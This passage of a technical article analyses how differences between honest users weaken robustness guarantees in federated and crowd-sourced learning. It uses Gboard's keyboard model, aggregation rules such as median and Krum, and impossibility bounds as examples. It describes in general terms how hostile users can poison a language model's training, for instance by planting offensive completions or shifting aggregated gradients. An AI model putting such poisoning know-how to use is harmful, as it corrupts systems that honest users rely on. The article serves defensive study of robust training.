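# How differences between users weaken the robustness guarantees of machine learning

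## Background: learning from many people's data when some are hostile

Gboard, Google's smartphone keyboard, suggests the next word as a person types. Training the language model behind these suggestions requires text like what people actually type, much of it in private chats. Google therefore used federated learning, in which users keep their data on their own devices and send only model updates to a central server. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) describes one such training run. In each round, the server sent the current model, which had 1.4 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to phones that were idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Each phone adjusted the parameters to fit its owner's text, about 400 sentences on average, and sent the result back. The server averaged the results from 100 to 500 phones and started the next round.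 After 3,000 rounds over four or five days, 1.5 million phones had processed 600 million sentences. On users' own text, the model's first suggestion matched the next word 15.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Gboard's older word-sequence model.

The server in this procedure takes every update on trust. A phone running altered software could send numbers that have nothing to do with anyone's typing, and someone who controls many phones could try to make the keyboard suggest an insult or a brand name to everybody. A robustness guarantee is a theorem that limits the damage. It supposes n users, of whom at most f are hostile, and the server does not know which. An honest user follows the procedure with their real data. A hostile one, "Byzantine" in the vocabulary of distributed computing, may send anything at all. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*,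 state the promise in a standard form. Write $L_H(\theta)$ for the loss (the average prediction error) of a model with parameters θ on the honest users' data. A training procedure is (f, ε)-resilient if the model $\hat\theta$ that it produces satisfies

$$L_H(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta L_H(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

whatever the f hostile users do. For the keyboard this means that predictions on honest people's text are at most ε worse than the best that any setting of the same model could achieve. The promise concerns an average, and it is weaker than it may sound: an attacker who plants one offensive completion after one rare phrase hardly changes the average loss, so a small ε does not exclude it.

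Crowd-sourcing raises the same problem. People give the operator the data itself, such as labels for animals in photographs, film ratings or judgements of which of two answers is better, and the operator trains a model on the pooled data. A hostile contributor can attack only by supplying bad data, whereas in federated learning they can also forge the update.

### Averaging, and what one user can do to an average

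A user's gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change by which that user's data would alter the model. Training usually aims to minimise the sum of the users' losses, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Each step therefore comes down to the same calculation: collect the gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$, average them, and move the parameters a short way against the average,

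$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i ,$$

where γ sets the length of the step. Gboard's version lets each phone take one or more steps before it reports, and weights each phone by its number of examples, but the server's part is still an average. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, conclude from this that secure training is unlikely to be easier than a much older statistical problem, estimating a mean when some of the sample is corrupt.

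The plain mean gives no protection against hostile users, because a single one can make the average equal any vector v. If there are n users and the others' gradients add up to s, the hostile user sends nv − s, and the average is v. An attacker who cannot see the others' gradients cannot set the average exactly, but can still shift it by any distance K by sending a vector of length nK.

An obvious remedy is to limit the length of each user's update. Gboard's later models have such a limit, though its purpose is privacy. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), phones scaled down their updates to a fixed maximum length, 5 for British English, and the server averaged updates from at least 6,500 phones in each round. A phone that applies the limit adds at most 5/6,500 to the average, less than 0.0008. But the scaling happens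 on the phone, which a hostile user controls. Even if the server enforced the limit, a group of hostile users could still push the average in the same direction round after round.

Robust training therefore replaces the mean with another aggregation rule, the formula a server uses to combine users' contributions. Four rules recur in the literature. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to five one-dimensional gradients: 1, 2, 2, 3 and 1,000. Only the 1,000 is hostile (f = 1). The mean of the four honest gradients is 2, and the mean of all five is 201.6.

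| Rule | What the server uses in place of the mean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | For each parameter separately, the middle value | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter separately, the mean of what remains after dropping the f largest and f smallest values | 2.33 |
| Geometric median | The vector with the smallest total distance to all the contributions | 2 |
| Krum | The one contribution with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours | 2 |

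All four rules ignore or discount whatever lies far from the rest, and this works only while honest users are the majority. A rule's breakdown point is the smallest hostile fraction δ = f/n at which its error can no longer be bounded. A single hostile user can make the error of the mean arbitrarily large, however large n is. No rule has a breakdown point above 1/2, because a hostile half could imitate an honest population with different views, and the server could not tell which half was honest.

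Xu and colleagues trained two of their models with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects users' privacy by showing the server only the sum of their updates. The server then can't use a median or Krum in its ordinary form, because both need the individual updates.

### How honest users differ

In the example with the number 1,000, the hostile gradient is easy to spot because the honest ones nearly agree. Whether they agree in practice depends on where their data come from. A convenient assumption is that the data are i.i.d., meaning that every data point is drawn independently from the same distribution, whoever supplies it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, instead uses two random draws. The first picks a user i, and the second picks an input x and its label y from that user's own distribution $P_i(x, y)$. Heterogeneity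 means that these distributions differ between honest users, which can happen in several ways.

Users' inputs can differ even when everyone would treat the same input the same way. One user may write about football and another about hospital shifts. In handwriting recognition, people write the same words with different stroke widths and slants. Label frequencies also differ. Some groups of users type certain emoji that others never use, and photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos. The same label can cover things that look different from place to place, such as parked cars, which may be covered in snow in some places. Users also have different amounts of data. In Gboard, the number of examples on a phone depends on how much its owner types, so an average weighted by number of examples gives heavy typists more influence.

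The remaining difference is harder to handle because honest users give different answers to the same question. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of the sentence "the greatest of all time tennis player is", which some people would complete with Roger Federer and others with Serena Williams or Rafael Nadal. A single model can in principle serve all users who share the same rule for assigning labels to inputs, even if they write about different topics. When their rules conflict, a single model can at best reproduce the proportions in the population, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggests that some form of personal model may then be essential.

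The mix of honest users also changes during training. Phones take part when they are charging and idle, which tends to be at night, so the regions supplying updates change with the hour.

### Heterogeneity and sampling noise

Two honest users' gradients can also differ because each has supplied little data. To see how this differs from heterogeneity, suppose a model has a single parameter, the log-odds of "Federer" against "Nadal" as the completion of the tennis sentence, and gives "Federer" the probability p. With the usual loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word the user typed), a user who wrote "Federer" in a share s of their m completions has the gradient p − s.

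If half the users in a population always write "Federer" and the other half always write "Nadal", the best common model has p = 1/2. At that model the users' gradients are −1/2 and +1/2, so their mean is zero and their mean squared distance from it is 1/4, however many completions each user supplies. If instead every user is undecided and writes either name with equal chance, the best model is the same, but the mean squared distance is about 1/(4m), where m is the number of completions per user. That is 1/4 when each user supplies one completion and 0.0025 when each supplies a hundred. The spread in the divided population is called heterogeneity, and the spread in the undecided population is sampling noise. At m = 1 the two populations produce the same data, so no analysis could tell them apart.

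The usual measure of heterogeneity generalises this calculation. Let $g_i(\theta)$ be the gradient of honest user i at the model θ, and $\bar g(\theta)$ the mean over the n − f honest users. Allouah and colleagues assume that for every θ

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \lVert g_i(\theta) - \bar g(\theta)\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \bar g(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the spread of the honest gradients. G² bounds this spread when the average gradient is zero, which happens when the changes that individual honest users want in the model cancel out. B limits how fast the spread can grow with the average gradient. In the divided tennis population, G² is at least 1/4. The spread matters for robustness because it limits how well an aggregation rule can do. Allouah and colleagues grade each rule by how far its output can lie from the mean of the honest vectors, relative to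 their spread.

A measured G also includes sampling noise, because it is defined using the gradients of the data that users actually hold. For a large model, noise can make up most of G. El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate the size of the noise in a simple case, where the gradient of one data point varies around the user's true mean with variance σ² in each of d parameters. The average over m data points is then typically σ√(d/m) away from that mean. With Gboard's figures, d = 1.4 million and m = 400 (counting each sentence as one data point), the distance is about 59σ, and a user would have to type 1.4 million sentences to reduce it to σ. This is only a rough guide, because gradients in real networks do not vary equally in every parameter. Still, it explains why honest users look very different from each other when a model has many parameters and each user has little data.

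The noise is worse for language data. Most ways of continuing a sentence are rare, and the lengths of the gradients for single pieces of text follow a power law. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values occur far more often than under a bell curve. One unusual sentence can dominate the average of a user's 400, so the sample misrepresents even the person who wrote it. If the tail is heavy enough for the variance to be infinite, the scatter also shrinks more slowly than 1/√m as data accumulate.

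*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) compared the directions of honest users' updates. When each user sent a single gradient step, the directions varied widely even if all users' data came from the same distribution (i.i.d.), and many pairs of updates were more than 90 degrees apart. When users trained locally for longer before reporting, the updates were almost parallel with i.i.d. data and less aligned with heterogeneous data.

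Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, used this point to criticise the measure itself. In their example, all users share one linear rule from input to label, the labels contain random errors, and each user has a small dataset. The spread of the gradients at the best model grows with the label errors, so it can be arbitrarily large. Yet plain averaging over very many users converges quickly to the right answer, because the individual errors cancel. They also tested how far users drift when each trains for several steps from the best common model. The average drift was close to zero on a range of realistic federated tasks, while the bounds derived from the spread of the gradients were much larger. A large G may therefore do no harm when all users are honest. This result does not extend to training with hostile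 users, because the errors cancel only if the server averages everybody, including the users far from the centre whom a robust rule discounts.

### How much real users differ, and how experiments imitate it

There are fewer measurements on real people than the number of federated learning papers suggests. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli et al., 2026) reviewed the commonly used datasets and found that most were not designed for federated learning. A few are naturally divided by user: handwritten characters by writer, lines from Shakespeare by speaking role, and tweets by account. The popular image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) have no such division, so experimenters must split the data among invented users.

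Hsu, Qi and Brown (2020), in *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution*, built two larger natural collections, one of wildlife photographs from 9,275 contributors to the site iNaturalist and one of landmark photographs from 1,262 contributors to Wikipedia. They measured how much each user's mix of classes differed from the whole collection's by adding up the absolute differences in each class's share of the photographs. The result is 0 for a user whose mix matches the collection's and 2 for one who shares no classes with it. The averages were close to the maximum, at 1.83 for wildlife and 1.94 for landmarks.

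Much of the apparent heterogeneity in these figures is sampling noise. The wildlife set has 120,300 photographs of 1,203 equally common species, an average of 13 photographs per contributor. Thirteen photographs can show at most 13 species, so anyone with 13 or fewer is at least 1.98 from the population, however representative their habits. The reported average distance is lower because it gives more weight to people with many photographs. The landmark contributors averaged 130 photographs each, and 130 random draws from 2,028 equally common landmarks would give a distance of about 1.88. Real differences exist, since red maples and Douglas firs grow in different parts of the United States, but this measure cannot show how large they are.

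Angles between updates have the same weakness. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) reports that different users' updates are nearly at right angles on questions and answers from the site Stack Overflow, divided by author, and on its other tasks. Independent noise in a space of many dimensions also produces right angles, so this does not prove that users want different models. Averaging can still work despite the differences between users. Hsu and colleagues reached 57.2% accuracy on the wildlife photographs, against 57.9% for training on the pooled data, by evening out the amount of data per user, adding momentum on the server (a running average of past updates) and averaging 100 users a round. Plain averaging of ten users a round reached only 41.3% after 5,000 rounds.

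Most experiments use artificial users instead, and make them with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) describes the method. The experimenter draws a list of class shares for each user, such as 60% cats, 30% lorries and 10% frogs, and then assigns images from an ordinary dataset to match. One number, α, controls how uneven the shares are, from a single class per user as α approaches zero to the same mixture for all users as α grows without limit. With ten equally common classes, the probability that two images from the same user share a class is 10% under identical mixtures, 25% at α = 0.5 and 55% at α = 0.1.

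This way of splitting data is still standard. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) calls it common practice and uses α = 0.5 to represent severe heterogeneity, even for a collection of mathematics problems, where the type of problem serves as the class. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) uses the same value to represent real-world variation in medical images. The split varies how often each label appears and, as a side effect, how much data each user has. All users' cat images, for example, come from the same pool, and every image keeps its original label, so no two honest users in such an experiment would label the same image differently.

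## What identical distributions contribute to a robustness proof

Most robustness guarantees for learning from users descend from a problem in statistics that has no users in it. A sample comes from one distribution, except for a small part that an adversary has supplied, and the task is to estimate the distribution's mean. Peter Huber gave the problem its standard form in 1964. In Huber's contamination model, every data point is an independent draw from the mixture

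$$P = (1-\delta)\,D + \delta\,N ,$$

where D is the honest distribution, N is any distribution the adversary likes and δ is the hostile fraction. This adversary can only add data, and chooses N without seeing the honest points. Many recent proofs allow a stronger one, who inspects a finished honest sample and replaces any fraction δ of it. Federated learning lies somewhere between the two models: hostile users may learn what others have sent, but they cannot delete an honest user's update. In both models the honest points are i.i.d. draws from D. For the moment, let each user contribute a single data point.

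### The median of a contaminated bell curve

Suppose D is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the server estimates μ by the median. The worst that Huber's adversary can do is to put all the hostile points on one side, say far above μ. Half of all the data must lie below the median, and everything down there is honest. The median therefore moves to the point x at which

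$$(1-\delta)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right) = \frac12 ,$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With 10% hostile data, Φ has to equal 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, which puts the median 0.14σ above the true mean. It makes no difference whether the hostile values are ten or ten billion. For small δ the shift is about 1.25δσ, because honest points are dense near the centre of a bell curve and the median has to pass only a few of them to make up for the hostile ones. The stronger adversary, who can also delete the lowest tenth of the honest points, gets Φ up to 0.6 and the shift up to 0.25σ, which is still of order δσ. To this one must add the ordinary sampling error of a median. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, gives the total for σ = 1 as $O(1/\sqrt n + \delta)$. The first term vanishes as the sample grows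 and the second does not.

No rule can eliminate the second term. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) sketches the proof, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose the honest distribution is one of two bell curves, centred at −0.14σ and +0.14σ. The area by which either curve rises above the other is 1/9. Whichever curve is the true one, an adversary who controls a tenth of the data can fill in the area where the other curve is higher, so that the resulting mixture is 0.9 times the higher of the two curves at every point. Because the mixture is the same in both cases, an estimator has to give the same answer in both, and in one of them it is wrong by at least 0.14σ. So for bell curves no rule can do better than the plain median, at least against Huber's adversary.

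### Heavier tails and more dimensions

Bell curves have thin tails, so extreme honest values are very rare. If we know only that the variance is at most σ², the unavoidable error rises from order δσ to order σ√δ. An honest distribution with that variance can have a share δ of its points at a distance of σ/√δ, since δ · σ²/δ = σ². These points contribute δ · σ/√δ = σ√δ to the mean, and the server cannot distinguish a genuine minority from an attack. With δ = 0.1, the points are about 3.2σ away and shift the mean by 0.32σ. With δ = 0.01, they shift it by 0.1σ, which is ten times δσ. Gradients of text, whose lengths follow a power law, resemble this case more than the bell curve.

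Without any condition on the tails, even i.i.d. data do not guarantee that the mean can be estimated robustly. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a distribution in which only one value has positive probability, δ, and that value is also the mean. With clean data the mean is easy to find, because it is the only value that occurs more than once. But an adversary who can replace a share δ of the sample can remove every copy of that value.

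If the server takes the median of each of a gradient's d parameters separately, the adversary can shift all d medians by 0.14σ at once, for a total error of 0.14σ√d. For a model the size of Gboard's, with 1.4 million parameters, that is about 165σ. The geometric median has the same weakness. Throwing out distant points does not solve this either, because in d dimensions an honest point typically lies about σ√d from the mean, so a hostile point at that distance cannot be identified on its own. The Tukey median, long known to statisticians, has an error that does not grow with d, but computing it is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large d.

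In 2016 two groups independently found efficient algorithms whose error depends little or not at all on d. These algorithms use the fact that hostile points can move the average far only if they push it in the same direction. Suppose a tenth of the points are hostile and shift the average by a distance s. Then the hostile points must lie about 10s away in that direction on average, so they add at least 0.1 · (10s)² = 10s² to the variance there. In general, a hostile fraction δ adds at least s²/δ. If honest data have variance at most σ² in every direction, a shift much larger than σ√δ is detectable because it raises the variance well above σ².

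The filtering algorithm computes the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance in that direction is no larger than honest data could produce, it outputs the average. Otherwise it removes points that lie far out in that direction and starts again. Each round removes some honest points, but more hostile ones. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2021) proved in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* that algorithms of this family achieve an error of the optimal order σ√δ, plus a sampling error close to the best possible, for any distribution with bounded variance.

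The sampling error matters when the model is large. It is of order σ√(d/n), for the plain mean as much as for a robust rule. With 1.4 million parameters and the 500 phones of a large Gboard round, √(d/n) is about 53, so the √δ term would add little to the total error. As a rough guide, the √δ term dominates only when a round has more than d/δ users, which here means 14 million. The bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues is smaller if gradients vary mostly in a few directions, because it then depends on a smaller "effective" dimension instead of d. This dimension is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction.

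### Where the proofs use the i.i.d. assumption

Filtering needs a standard for how much variance is too much. Identical distributions provide one, because independent draws from the same distribution scatter predictably. For normal data, one can calculate how many honest points should lie beyond any given distance. The version of the algorithm that Kamath describes looks for a cut-off beyond which there are far more points than expected, and removes those points.

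The assumption also makes it safe to lose honest users. Every robust rule ignores or discounts some of them along with the attackers, and nobody can control which. This does no harm if the honest users who remain have nearly the same mean as all the honest users together. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, made a definition out of this property. A set S of points is (ρ, δ)-resilient around μ if every subset T that contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of S satisfies

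$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T} x_i - \mu \Big\rVert \le \rho .$$

Resilience is enough to estimate the mean if we ignore computing time. Suppose 10 of 100 users are hostile. The server searches for 90 users whose contributions form a resilient set, meaning here that the mean of any subset containing at least eight ninths of them lies within ρ of the set's centre. It then outputs that centre. Such a set exists because the 90 honest users form one. The server may find a different set, but at least 80 of its members are honest, since only 10 users are hostile. These honest members make up at least eight ninths of both sets, so their mean lies within ρ of both centres. The server's output is therefore within 2ρ of the honest users' centre, even though the server never identifies the hostile users.

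How small ρ can be again depends on the tails of the distribution. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, dropping the highest ninth moves the mean by 0.21 standard deviations. For other distributions with the same variance, the shift can be as large as 0.35.

Resilience is a property of a finite set of points, and its definition does not involve a probability distribution. I.i.d. sampling is used only to prove that the honest points are resilient. Diakonikolas and Kane use a closely related condition, stability, which requires that both the mean and the variance change little when any small part of the sample is removed. They show that a large enough i.i.d. sample from a well-behaved distribution is stable with high probability, and note that all known algorithms for robust mean estimation use this condition or a variant of it.

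Users who differ can therefore also form a resilient set, but with a larger ρ. In the divided tennis population, with 45 fans of each player, the honest average is 50% for "Federer". Removing ten Federer fans lowers it to 35/80, or 43.75%. If all 90 users are instead undecided and complete the sentence 100 times each, their individual shares scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and removing the ten with the highest Federer shares lowers the average by only about one point. With 10,000 completions each, the average falls by about a tenth of a point. Among the fans, the loss stays at 6.25 points however many completions each one provides.

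### A worked example: the median of users' averages

The effect of more data per user is easiest to calculate for the median. Suppose every user holds m data points and sends their average, and 10% of the users are hostile. If all honest users share one distribution with standard deviation σ, their averages have standard deviation σ/√m and become closer to normally distributed as m grows. The hostile users can then shift the median by 0.14σ/√m. For m = 1, this result assumes that the data themselves are normal.

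Next, let the honest users differ. Each has a true mean of their own, and these means scatter around the population mean in a bell curve with standard deviation τ. An honest average now varies for two reasons, and the possible shift becomes

$$0.14\,\sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}} .$$

The table shows this shift for identical users and for users with τ = 0.1σ, assuming there are enough users that the median's sampling error is negligible.

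| Data points per user (m) | Identical users (τ = 0) | Differing users (τ = 0.1σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14σ | 0.14σ |
| 100 | 0.014σ | 0.020σ |
| 10,000 | 0.0014σ | 0.014σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00014σ | 0.014σ |

With one data point per user (m = 1), noise hides the differences between users, but with a hundred the differences already matter. From ten thousand on, more data per user barely reduces the damage from the attack if the users differ, while for identical users every hundredfold increase in m still cuts the damage to a tenth. Differences between users leave an error of 0.14τ however much data the server collects. Adding users does not lower this error floor, because the formula does not contain the number of users, n.

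Users with different data distributions can still be i.i.d. if each user is an independent draw from one population of users, as in the two-stage model in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. The theorem about the median then applies to the users' averages as before, with √(τ² + σ²/m) in place of σ, but the error no longer falls to zero as m grows. A paper that assumes i.i.d. data may be applying the assumption to the users or to the data points of all users together, and only the stronger assumption about data points makes the error vanish.

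The example also makes the favorable assumption that the users' means are symmetric. Real habits can be lopsided, and then the median differs from the mean even without an attacker. Suppose 70 out of 100 honest users always write "Federer" and 30 always write "Nadal". The average share for "Federer" is 70%, but the median share is 100%. When a model gives "Federer" a probability of 0.7, the gradient is −0.3 for each Federer fan and +0.7 for each Nadal fan. The mean gradient is zero, so plain averaging leaves the model unchanged. The median gradient is −0.3, so training with the median keeps raising the probability of "Federer" until the probability of "Nadal" is close to zero. A trimmed mean that drops the ten highest and ten lowest shares does better, but still gives 75%.

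If instead each of the 100 users wrote "Federer" 70% of the time and supplied a hundred completions, their shares would cluster around 70%, and the median and the trimmed mean would both be close to that. Averaging m draws from one distribution reduces skew as well as noise when m is large. The gap between the median and the mean of such averages shrinks in proportion to 1/m, faster than the spread of the averages does. If the skew comes from differences between users, more data per user does not remove it.

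### Learning from one pool and from many sources

The same contrast appears in the theory of learning whole models, where the trained model is judged by its error rate. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that if an adversary alters each training example with probability δ, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below δ/(1 − δ), even if a perfect model exists and the data are unlimited. With δ = 0.1, that limit is 11%. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) describes this result and a later one by Bshouty and colleagues, in which the adversary chooses which examples to alter and the limit rises to 2δ, or 20% for δ = 0.1.

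Suppose a pool of 100 labelled photographs contains 90 honest ones, and ten of those, one ninth, show huskies labelled "dog". The adversary contributes ten more huskies, labelled "wolf". The pool would look the same if "wolf" were the correct label and the adversary had written "dog". A learner who picks the wrong label will misclassify a ninth of all honest photographs, which is where the figure of 11% comes from. A larger pool with the same proportions would not help the learner tell which label is correct.

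Now suppose the server also records who sent each photograph. Nine honest users each sent ten, about one of them a husky, and one hostile user sent all the "wolves". The photographs are the same as before, but grouping them by sender shows that nine users disagree with one.

Konstantinov and colleagues turned this advantage into a general theorem. It covers any class in which training error approaches true error for all models at once as the sample grows. If fewer than half of the sources are hostile and all honest data are i.i.d., a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best model in the class as m grows.

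Their learner measures the distance between every pair of sources, defined as the largest difference in average loss between the two for any model in the class. It trusts a source if its distance to at least half of the others is below a threshold, and then trains as usual on all the trusted data. A trusted source must be close to at least one honest source, because the hostile ones are too few to make up half. So even a hostile source that passes the test can do little damage. The i.i.d. assumption determines how strict the threshold can be. When honest sources share a distribution, the distances between them shrink at a known rate as m grows, so the learner can tighten the threshold with m and still keep all of them. If honest users disagree about labels, these distances level off above zero, and a threshold that keeps all the honest users must stay loose enough to let some harmful sources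 through.

The resulting error, over and above that of the best model, is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(n-f)\,m}} + \frac{\delta}{\sqrt m}$$

for many common model classes, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 1,000 users, a tenth of them hostile, and 100 data points each, the two terms are 0.003 and 0.01. A user who learns alone from 100 points has an error of order 0.1. On these assumptions, honest users gain a good deal from pooling their data even in bad company. Konstantinov and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees for robust gradient descent have nearly the same form. Those of Yin and colleagues (2018), for example, contain an additional term of order 1/m, which is also the size of the gap between the median and the mean of skewed data.

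The paper also proves that a learner loses this protection if it merges all the sources into one pool before training. For some distributions, a fixed set of hostile sources can push such a learner's error above δ/(8(1 − δ)) with a probability of more than 1/20, for every n and m, even though a perfect model exists. This adversary is weaker than Kearns and Li's because it cannot alter the honest sources' data. Robust learning therefore depends on the record of which source sent which data, which merging destroys.

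The other theorem is that more sources cannot replace more data per source. For any learner, there is a case in which its error exceeds δ/(8m) with a probability of more than 1/20. This bound does not depend on n. Suppose, in the husky example, that huskies are rarer, one photograph in 90, and that 90 honest and ten hostile users send ten photographs each. Only about ten of the honest users will have a husky. The ten hostile users can each send one with the opposite label, which ties the vote. Recruiting a thousand times as many users of both kinds leaves it tied. If everyone sends 100 photographs instead, about 60 honest users have a husky and the ten hostile users lose the vote. The lower bound is small, 0.000125 for δ = 0.1 and m = 100, and well below the error that the earlier theorem guarantees. But it holds for every class of models that contains two models that agree on one input and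 differ on another.

### Untrusted batches, and what the target is

All of these guarantees assume that honest users share one distribution. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, allowed them to differ. Their motivating example is a phone keyboard that has to learn which words follow a given phrase. In the formal problem there is a target distribution p. Each honest user draws m words from a distribution of their own, which lies within η of p in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of words). A fraction δ of users may send anything. Qiao and Valiant's algorithm estimates p with an error of

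$$O\!\left(\eta + \frac{\delta}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

when δ is below 1/900 and there are enough users.

The second term shrinks because a batch of words from one person carries more information than the same number of words from strangers. If two candidate distributions differ by a small amount a, a single word hardly helps to tell them apart, but the distributions of whole batches of m words differ by about a√m. A hostile fraction δ of users can hide a difference of about δ between batch distributions, which corresponds to a difference of only about δ/√m between the underlying distributions. With m = 400, the number of sentences on an average Gboard phone, that is about δ/20.

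Qiao and Valiant also proved that the form of the bound is optimal. If both the users' distance and the error are measured in total variation, their construction shows that no algorithm can promise, with a probability above 1/2, an error smaller than η + δ/√(8m), even with infinitely many users. (The theorem itself has 2η + δ/√(2m), because it measures the error on a scale that is twice the total variation distance.)

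The first algorithm took time exponential in the vocabulary size. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, found polynomial-time algorithms with a slightly larger error. They treated each user's word frequencies as a point in a space with one dimension per word. If all honest users share the distribution p, then p is the mean of the honest points, so the task is again robust mean estimation. Chen, Li and Moitra (2020), in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches*, combined this with a filtering method by Jain and Orlitsky and reduced the second term to (δ/√m)√(log(1/δ)) in polynomial time.

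Jain and Orlitsky's filter relies directly on honest users having identical distributions. If every honest user writes "Federer" with probability q, the variance of their shares must be q(1 − q)/m. The filter subtracts this allowance from the variance it observes and treats the excess as a sign of attack. For q = 1/2 and m = 400, the allowance is 0.000625. In the divided population, the variance is 0.25 even without an attack, which is 400 times the allowance. The error bound accounts for such users through η, but here η is 1/2, so the bound permits an error of order 1/2 in estimating a probability, which makes it uninformative.

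The error of η in the lower bound arises because the target is defined as some distribution near all the honest users, and several distributions fit that description. The proof does not show that attackers can do this much damage because users differ. In Qiao and Valiant's construction, all honest users have the same distribution, and the target p is a different distribution at a distance of η from it. Suppose there are no hostile users and every honest user writes "Federer" exactly half the time. If η = 0.1, the target may be 40% or 60%, and no one could tell which from any amount of data.

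Federated training usually has a more definite target, the model that minimises the honest users' average loss. With no attackers and unlimited data, plain averaging finds the honest average exactly, however much the users differ. In the worked example, where the average was the target, hostile users making up a tenth of the total could add an error of 0.14τ, where τ measures the users' spread. Proving a lower bound on the error for this target requires a construction in which the honest users differ and the hostile users exploit those differences.

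## Why no method can tell a hostile user from an unusual honest one

Suppose 100 users each send a number to a server, which must estimate the average of the honest users' numbers. Ninety users send −1 and ten send +1. The server is told that ten users are hostile, but not which ten.

The hostile users may be the ten who sent +1, in which case all 90 honest users sent −1 and the honest mean is −1. Or they may be ten of the users who sent −1. Then 80 honest users sent −1 and ten sent +1, so the honest mean is −70/90, or about −0.778.

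The server receives the same hundred numbers in both cases, so any method must give the same answer in both. The two possible means are 0.222 apart, so any answer is at least 0.111 from one of them, and no method can guarantee a smaller error. Picking an answer at random does not help, because the errors of any answer in the two cases add up to at least 0.222, so the average error is still at least 0.111 in one of the cases.

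If the minority is honest, hostile users can make it look smaller than it is by copying the majority, which takes no special skill. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes the same problem for a server that receives a "weird" update. The update may be an attack, which the server should ignore, or it may come from someone with rare and valuable data, in which case the server should keep it.

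The server can only choose which mistake to risk. The plain mean, −0.8, is wrong by 0.2 if the minority is hostile and by 0.022 if it is honest. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all return −1, which is exactly right if the minority is hostile and wrong by 0.222 if it is honest. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that its method, like all methods of this kind, filters out outliers and may discard minorities whose views are very different.

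The argument works only because the server has to allow for honest users who send +1 while most others send −1. If the server knew that all honest users agree, it could trust the 90 identical answers and the error would be zero. If it knew only that honest answers lie within 0.1 of each other, it could still identify the ten users at +1 as hostile. Hostile users could send −0.9 instead, but the same calculation then gives an unavoidable error of only 0.0056. The unavoidable error therefore depends on how much variation among honest users the guarantee has to cover.

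### The floor in general form

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove the result for vectors in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. Let every honest vector have length at most Δ, place n − f users at one point on the edge of this range and f users at the opposite point, and compare the same two cases. No method can guarantee a squared error below

$$\left(\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2\Delta^2 .$$

In the example, Δ = 1, so the formula gives (10/90)² = 0.0123, which is the square of 0.111. If users instead send the share of their completions that are "Federer", which lies between 0 and 1, the radius is 1/2 and the lower bound on the error is 5.6 percentage points.

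The radius is a crude measure because one extreme user can determine it. Karimireddy and colleagues instead use the spread of honest gradients, which they bound by G² at every model (B = 0). They prove that for any training algorithm, some honest losses within this bound lead to a model where the squared length of the average honest gradient is at least of order δG². The average honest loss is then at least of order δG²/μ above its minimum, where μ is the curvature of that loss. This means that at a distance r from the best model, the loss is at least μr²/2 above its minimum.

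One formula contains δ² and the other only δ, but they agree in the example. Give each user the loss ½(θ − x), where x is the number they sent, with the bracket squared:

$$L_i(\theta) = \tfrac12(\theta - x_i)^2 .$$

The gradient is θ − x_i, the curvature is 1, and the best common model is the honest mean. If the minority is honest, the spread of the gradients is 0.395 at every θ, so G² = 0.395 covers both cases. Allouah and colleagues give the bound on the squared gradient with its constants, and for B = 0 it is

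$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\cdot G^2 = \frac14\cdot 0.125\cdot 0.395 = 0.0123 ,$$

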